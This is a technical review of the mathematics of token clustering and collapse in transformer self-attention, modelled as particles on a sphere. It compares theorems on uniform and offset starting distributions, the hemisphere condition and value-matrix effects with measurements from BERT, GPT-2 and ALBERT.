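The operation $P_x$ removes the part of the attention output that points along the token, because normalisation would cancel it. The query, key and value matrices are the identity, so $a_{ij}$ is proportional to $e^{\beta x_i\cdot x_j}$. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all tokens that gives more weight to similar tokens. The model has one head, no feed-forward network and no causal mask.

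Geshkovski and colleagues also define an energy, the average of $e^{\beta x\cdot y}/(2\beta)$ over all pairs of tokens, and prove that it rises with time. The energy is lowest for the uniform distribution on the sphere and highest when all tokens are at a single point.

Several later papers replace the softmax denominator with the constant $n$. This changes each token's speed but not its direction, so times in the two versions are not comparable.

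### What moves the tokens

If the density of tokens is exactly uniform, the tokens don't move, because by symmetry the weighted average around any token points along that token, and $P_x$ removes it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, note that no other density on the sphere is stationary. The uniform density is therefore a special case, even if a theorist chooses it as a neutral starting point.

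For any other distribution $\mu$, the velocity is a gradient along the sphere:

$$v(x)=\frac1\beta\,\nabla\log\int e^{\beta x\cdot y}\,d\mu(y)$$

Geshkovski and colleagues put the factor $1/\beta$ inside the logarithm, where differentiation would remove it, but they place it correctly in their formula for the circle. The integral is a blurred copy of the density. As $\beta$ grows, the blur shrinks and the velocity approaches $\nabla\log\rho(x)/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the density. Tokens then move towards denser regions, more slowly for larger $\beta$.

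That limit needs $\beta$ to be much larger than the width $d$, because otherwise the weights $e^{\beta x\cdot y}$ don't pick out a neighbourhood. Hidden states of width 768 at $\beta=10$ are nowhere near it. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives a better guide there:

$$v(x)\approx P_x\big(m+\beta\,\Sigma x\big)$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the tokens and $\Sigma$ their covariance. A common offset pulls every token towards $m$, with a strength that doesn't depend on $\beta$. Unequal spread pushes tokens towards both ends of the directions in which they already vary most. For uniform tokens, $m$ is zero and $\Sigma x$ points along $x$, so both effects vanish.

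The expansion fails for tight clumps. At $\beta=10$, a token gives each near-copy a weight of about $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ and each unrelated token a weight of about 1. A clump that holds one token in a thousand therefore outweighs the rest of the text by a factor of about 22 for its own members, so they mostly pull on one another.

The second-order formula is exact for Gaussian tokens without normalisation. The velocity $m+\beta\Sigma x$ is linear in $x$, so a Gaussian cloud stays Gaussian as it moves, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of its covariance obeys $\dot\lambda=2\beta\lambda^2$. The solution is $\lambda_0/(1-2\beta\lambda_0t)$, so the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the others keeps growing. If one direction starts with 10% more variance than each of the others, it has twice as much as each of them by the time its variance has grown tenfold, and eleven times as much by the time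 it has grown a hundredfold. Normalisation would limit the tokens' lengths, but attention with identity matrices would still tend to amplify unequal spread.

### How much an offset speeds up the collapse

Geshkovski and colleagues solve one case completely. If all tokens start perpendicular to one another, every pair keeps the same cosine $c$ at all later times, and

$$\dot c=\frac{2(1-c)\big((n-1)c+1\big)}{e^{\beta(1-c)}+n-1}$$

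The symmetry argument behind this equation works whenever all pairs of tokens start with the same cosine, so the equation also describes tokens that begin in an even cone. Integrating it for 1,000 tokens at $\beta=10$ gives the following times.

| Starting cosine between tokens | Time until the cosine reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 51 |
| 0.05 | about 9 |
| 0.5 | about 1.1 |

If each layer counted as one unit of time, perpendicular tokens would need about fifty layers to collapse this far, and tokens with a mean cosine of 0.5 would need about one. Real layers often make smaller changes than this assumes, so the ratios between rows are more useful than the numbers themselves.

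Tokens that start perpendicular collapse slowly for two reasons. Each token gives nearly all of its attention to itself, its only exact match, and this doesn't move it. The rest goes to the 999 other tokens, which pull in perpendicular directions and largely cancel out. When tokens start at a cosine of 0.5, attention is less concentrated, so most of it goes to the other tokens, which all pull towards the shared direction. So the offset that makes attention less concentrated in a single layer also speeds up the collapse over many layers.

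Geshkovski and colleagues extend the result from perpendicular tokens to uniform random ones, with probability at least $1-2n^2d^{-1/64}$. For 32 tokens, this bound is positive only if the width $d$ exceeds about $10^{212}$, so it guarantees nothing at practical sizes. In their simulations with 32 tokens, however, the equation's prediction of when the tokens merge becomes more accurate as the width grows.

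### The hemisphere condition

A different theorem, by Geshkovski and colleagues, does not assume uniformity. If all tokens start in one open hemisphere, meaning that some vector $w$ has a positive dot product with each of them, they converge to a single point exponentially fast. The result allows arbitrary query and key matrices, but the value matrix must still be the identity.

The proof tracks the token that is lowest along $w$. Along $w$, its velocity is

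$$\sum_j a_{ij}\big(x_j\cdot w-(x_i\cdot x_j)(x_i\cdot w)\big)$$

Since $x_i$ is the lowest token, $x_j\cdot w\ge x_i\cdot w$ for every $j$. The cosine $x_i\cdot x_j$ is at most 1, so no term in the sum is negative and the lowest token can't move lower. The argument requires only that the attention weights are positive, so it holds for any $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

Three situations satisfy the condition:

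- **Linearly independent tokens.** The equations $x_i\cdot w=1$ then have a solution. Random tokens are almost surely independent when there are no more of them than dimensions.
- **Moderately many uniform tokens.** Wendel's theorem gives the probability that $n$ uniform tokens share a hemisphere as $2^{-(n-1)}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$. At $n=2d$ this is exactly one half, and it drops steeply after that. At width 768, it is one half for 1,536 tokens and below $10^{-28}$ for 2,048.
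- **A narrow enough cone.** If every token has a positive component along the cone's axis, the axis itself serves as $w$, however many tokens there are.

When a text has more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, an uneven starting distribution matters most for the condition that all tokens lie in one hemisphere. If the tokens were uniformly distributed, a context of 128,000 tokens at width 4,096 would essentially never fit in a hemisphere.

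A small offset is enough to change that. If hidden states of width 768 have a mean cosine of 0.05 and are otherwise evenly spread, their average component along the shared direction is 0.22, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. Only about one token in ten billion would fall far enough below average, more than six standard deviations, to land in the other hemisphere. Real hidden states are less regular, though, and a few stray tokens can break the condition.

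The theorem implies little about models of ordinary depth. The convergence rate in its proof is $1/(2ne^{2\beta})$, which for 1,000 tokens at $\beta=10$ gives a timescale of about $10^{12}$ units. Tokens in a cone collapse far faster, as the table shows, but the guarantee has to cover the worst arrangement in the hemisphere.

Tokens can also eventually collapse without starting in a single hemisphere. Geshkovski and colleagues cite a theorem that with identity matrices, in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement of finitely many tokens converges to a single point, at any $\beta$. In this model, the starting arrangement mostly determines how long the collapse takes and what happens on the way.

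### Starting from an uneven density

If the number of tokens is infinite and a density describes them, uniformly distributed tokens never move, whereas a finite uniform sample eventually collapses. Theorems about finite texts don't automatically carry over to the infinite case, because the density approximates a finite set of tokens less well as time passes.

Chen and colleagues prove a collapse theorem for densities that need not be uniform or confined to a hemisphere. It has three conditions:

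1. The mean of the tokens is not zero, so there is a common offset.
2. The density is square-integrable, which rules out repeated tokens and tokens that lie exactly on a curve or other thin surface.
3. $\beta$ is below a threshold that depends on the starting density.

After some initial time, the typical distance from a single point is then at most a constant times $e^{-t/100}$. This bound halves every 69 units of time, so it too shrinks slowly compared with the depth of real models. The initial time and the constant depend on the starting density as well.

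The theorem depends on the offset, so it does not cover tokens that have unequal spread around a mean of zero. The second condition fits language poorly, because words recur. It also excludes the circles and spirals that *Fractional neural attention* plotted for the tokens of one sentence, if they are taken literally as curves. Chen and colleagues believe their techniques extend to tokens on a smooth surface of lower dimension.

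A counterexample shows why $\beta$ has to be small. Chen and colleagues place a third of the tokens within 0.01 radians of one point on a circle and the rest equally close to the opposite point. The mean cosine is about 0.11, so there is a clear offset. At $\beta=100$, however, the pull between the clumps is roughly $e^{200}$ times weaker than the pull within a clump, and the two clumps never meet. So when attention is sharp enough, clumping determines the outcome even if there is an offset.

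Tokens that start in a narrow cap provably converge fast at any $\beta$, provided the cap's half-angle $\alpha$ satisfies $10(1+\sqrt\beta)\tan\alpha\le1$. At $\beta=10$, $\alpha$ can be at most about 1.4°, so the tokens must already be nearly identical.

### Several clusters before the last one

In simulations on a circle, tokens first gather into several clusters, which persist for a long time before they merge. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) explains how these metastable clusters arise from a uniform sample.

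A sample of $n$ uniform tokens has random irregularities of relative size about $1/\sqrt n$. These irregularities are a sum of waves around the circle, where wave $k$ has $k$ peaks, and each wave provably grows exponentially at its own rate. The fastest wave soon dominates, and its peaks become the clusters. Its number of peaks depends on $\beta$ and is roughly $\sqrt\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. In simulations with 10,000 tokens, $\beta=5$ gave three clusters and $\beta=7$ gave four, as predicted. The time until the pattern becomes visible grows like $\log n$, because the fastest wave has to grow from $1/\sqrt n$ to a fixed size. Simulations with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens confirmed this.

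The theory assumes a uniform start because of "the absence of a preferential direction in embedding space". Measurements of trained models contradict this, and the theory can be used to estimate the consequences. An offset shared by all tokens is a wave with one peak, but its starting size is fixed, whereas random irregularities start at a size of order $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ tokens. At $\beta=5$, the one-peak wave grows about a quarter as fast as the three-peak wave. By a rough estimate from these rates, the offset still dominates at 10,000 tokens if the mean cosine exceeds about 0.09. With a million tokens, 0.03 is enough because the random irregularities start smaller.

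Width matters even more, because the same growth rates imply that for wide vectors the one-peak pattern grows fastest until $\beta$ reaches about $2d/3$, which is 512 at width 768 and 85 at width 128. The query and key lengths measured in trained models correspond to a $\beta$ of about 20 to 35. In that range, a large uniform sample in this model would drift into a cone without first forming several clusters. Multiple clusters at these values of $\beta$ would have to come from clumps present at the start, such as repeated or related words, or from the learned matrices.

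### Dropping the identity matrices

The collapse results above all fix the value matrix to the identity, which makes tokens attract one another. Geshkovski and colleagues point out that with $W_V=-I$ tokens repel and the energy falls instead. The same starting distribution can therefore lead to opposite outcomes.

Kuehn and Yoon (2026), in *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics*, study the cases between these extremes. They assume that the value matrix is symmetric and equals $W_Q^\top W_K$, the matrix that sets the attention scores. The outcome then depends on its eigenvalues:

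- If one positive eigenvalue exceeds all others in absolute value, tokens that start on one side of a suitable cone align with its eigenvector.
- If all eigenvalues are negative, two tokens end up on opposite sides of the sphere, generically along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. The proof of this case covers only two tokens.

Once tokens have merged into one point $x$, they move with velocity $P_x W_V x$. If $W_V$ is the identity, this velocity is zero and the point stays where it formed, so its final direction depends on the starting offset. If the eigenvalues of $W_V$ are unequal, the point turns towards the leading eigenvector, and the starting offset determines only which of the two ends of that axis it approaches.

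*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) uses separate layers instead of continuous time, lets the matrices differ from layer to layer, and allows causal masks. If every value matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects the tokens, the tokens still converge to a common point. For a causal mask, the theorem requires that no pair of tokens starts with a negative cosine, which is stricter than requiring them to share a hemisphere. Tokens within 45° of a common axis satisfy this condition, but a large uniform sample almost never does, because about half of its pairs have negative cosines.

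Wu and colleagues' layers replace each token with its attention output instead of adding the output to the token. The difference matters for value matrices like the orthogonal matrix $-I$. In these layers, $-I$ flips all tokens together without changing the cosines between them, so the tokens still collapse. In the particle model, which adds the output, the same matrix drives the tokens apart.

They also construct value matrices that prevent collapse. In the simplest example, two tokens in the plane attend causally with equal weights, and the value matrix is a shear with strength $w>1$. The first token settles at $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. If it settles at $(0,1)$, the second settles at $(-1/w,\,-\sqrt{1-1/w^2})$ from a suitable range of starting points. For $w=2$, the tokens end up 150° apart. In higher dimensions, a similar matrix gives resting arrangements of every rank from one to the maximum,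 and tokens starting anywhere in a whole region never collapse to rank one. In simulations, though, the arrangements attracted only tokens that started nearby.

Wu and colleagues observe that the full-rank arrangement looks anisotropic, as in real models, because the tokens concentrate along one axis. But in the example they write out, successive tokens alternate between the two ends of that axis, forming two opposed clumps with little or no common offset. Neither the stable rank, which they use as their index, nor the absolute cosines they measure in trained models distinguishes this arrangement from a cone.

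### Where the tokens of trained models start

Wu and colleagues checked the starting cosines on three 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia. In BERT and ALBERT, all pairwise cosines were non-negative. By comparison, 128 tokens drawn uniformly from the sphere would have about 4,000 negative cosines among their 8,128 pairs, so these starting positions are far from uniform. They also meet the condition of the causal theorem. But three excerpts is a very small sample, and BERT and ALBERT don't use causal masks.

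They then ran 3,000 such excerpts through BERT with some components removed. With attention alone, the tokens' distance from their average fell exponentially towards zero under every mask, including in the pretrained version. Masks that let tokens attend only to their neighbours slowed the fall. Adding LayerNorm to randomly initialised attention layers stopped the fall, even over 128 layers. In the pretrained model, LayerNorm and the residual connections together kept the tokens apart.

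This measure can stay well above zero even when the tokens form a narrow cone. For $n$ unit vectors with mean cosine $c$, it is about $\sqrt{n(1-c)}$. With 128 tokens, it is 11.3 for perpendicular vectors and still 3.6 at a mean cosine of 0.9. Wu and colleagues' measurements on complete pretrained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models are consistent with this, since the tokens kept full rank in every layer while their absolute cosines rose.

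### Trained weights against random weights

Geshkovski and colleagues tested one trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, on a single Wikipedia paragraph. The share of token pairs with a cosine similarity near 1 kept growing until the last layer, and running the model for twice as many layers strengthened the effect. ALBERT is the trained model that most resembles the theory because its layers share their weights.

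A blog post from July 2026 reports a broader test. It compared trained versions of GPT-2 in four sizes, ALBERT in two and BERT with random versions of GPT-2 Large and ALBERT base, whose weights had the same norms as the trained ones. The inputs were nine prompts of up to about 512 tokens, among them an encyclopedia paragraph, Python code, a passage of Camus in French and a row of repeated full stops. The main results for GPT-2 Large were:

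| Quantity | Particle model with identity matrices | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with cosine above 0.9 | All pairs in the end | Most pairs by layer 5 | Far fewer, mostly within clusters |
| Effective rank, entropy of singular values | Falls to 1 | Falls quickly | About 250 |
| Number of clusters | One in the end | Under 35 | About 50 |
| Energy | Rises | Rises | Rises and falls |

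The most direct test of the theory is whether the energy rises steadily, and it did not in any trained model, on any prompt or at any $\beta$ tested. ALBERT's tokens stayed apart for the number of layers it was trained with. When the base version, trained with 12 layers, was run for more, its tokens merged almost completely at around layer 20.

The random models are weaker evidence of attraction between similar tokens than they seem. Random heads spread their attention fairly evenly, so each head adds nearly the same vector to every token. That alone produces a growing common offset, even without attraction. The two mechanisms would look alike in uncentred cosines and in the energy. Subtracting the mean hidden state of each text would help to separate them, but the post doesn't report centred values.

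The cluster counts depend heavily on the method. The post used HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and leaves the other tokens unassigned, and it accepted groups of just two tokens. Two occurrences of the same word could therefore count as a cluster before attention is applied. This may be why all the trained models had about 50 clusters, since they received the same prompts. The prompts also limit the effective rank. The post describes it as strange that models 768 to 1,600 dimensions wide all have a rank near 250, but the rank of a cloud can't exceed its number of tokens, and no prompt had many more than 500.

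In trained GPT-2 Large, tokens outside any cluster made up only half of the tokens but received almost 90% of the attention from about layer 7 onwards. This is the opposite of what happens when attention mostly strengthens clusters. As the post suggests, an attention sink at the first token could explain much of it. The sample is small (nine prompts and two random models), and the author labelled several explanatory passages as machine-generated. These weaknesses make the exact numbers unreliable, but the difference between trained and random GPT-2 Large is large enough that they are unlikely to reverse it.

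### Uniform start or identity matrices?

For claims about where the tokens end up, assuming identity matrices is riskier than assuming a uniform start. With identity matrices, tokens collapse from almost every start, uniform or not, but changing the value matrix to $-I$ or to a shear can prevent collapse from the same start. The comparison of GPT-2 models is consistent with this. Tokens in the random model collapsed even though their cosines began with a narrower bell curve, closer to that of a uniform sample, while tokens in the trained model began with a wider curve and did not collapse.

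Geshkovski and colleagues also simulated random query, key and value matrices and found similar clustering, and random networks collapsed too in the blog post's experiments, so the identity matrices alone don't explain the collapse. The particle model lacks feed-forward layers and whatever training puts into the weights. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the other components matter as much as the learned matrices, because pretrained attention layers on their own still collapsed.

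The uniform start is at least as weak a basis for claims about timing and intermediate clusters. The $\log n$ waiting time and the predicted number of clusters both come from random irregularities in an otherwise even sample, and a modest offset shared by all the tokens can overwhelm those irregularities. Relaxing only one of the two assumptions doesn't help much here, since most of the theorems that allow uneven starts still use the identity as the value matrix.

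An experiment could separate the two assumptions by feeding uniform random vectors into a trained model's layers and running the particle model from the trained model's real hidden states. None of these studies did this. In the blog post, the random and trained versions of GPT-2 Large differed in both their starting vectors and their layers.
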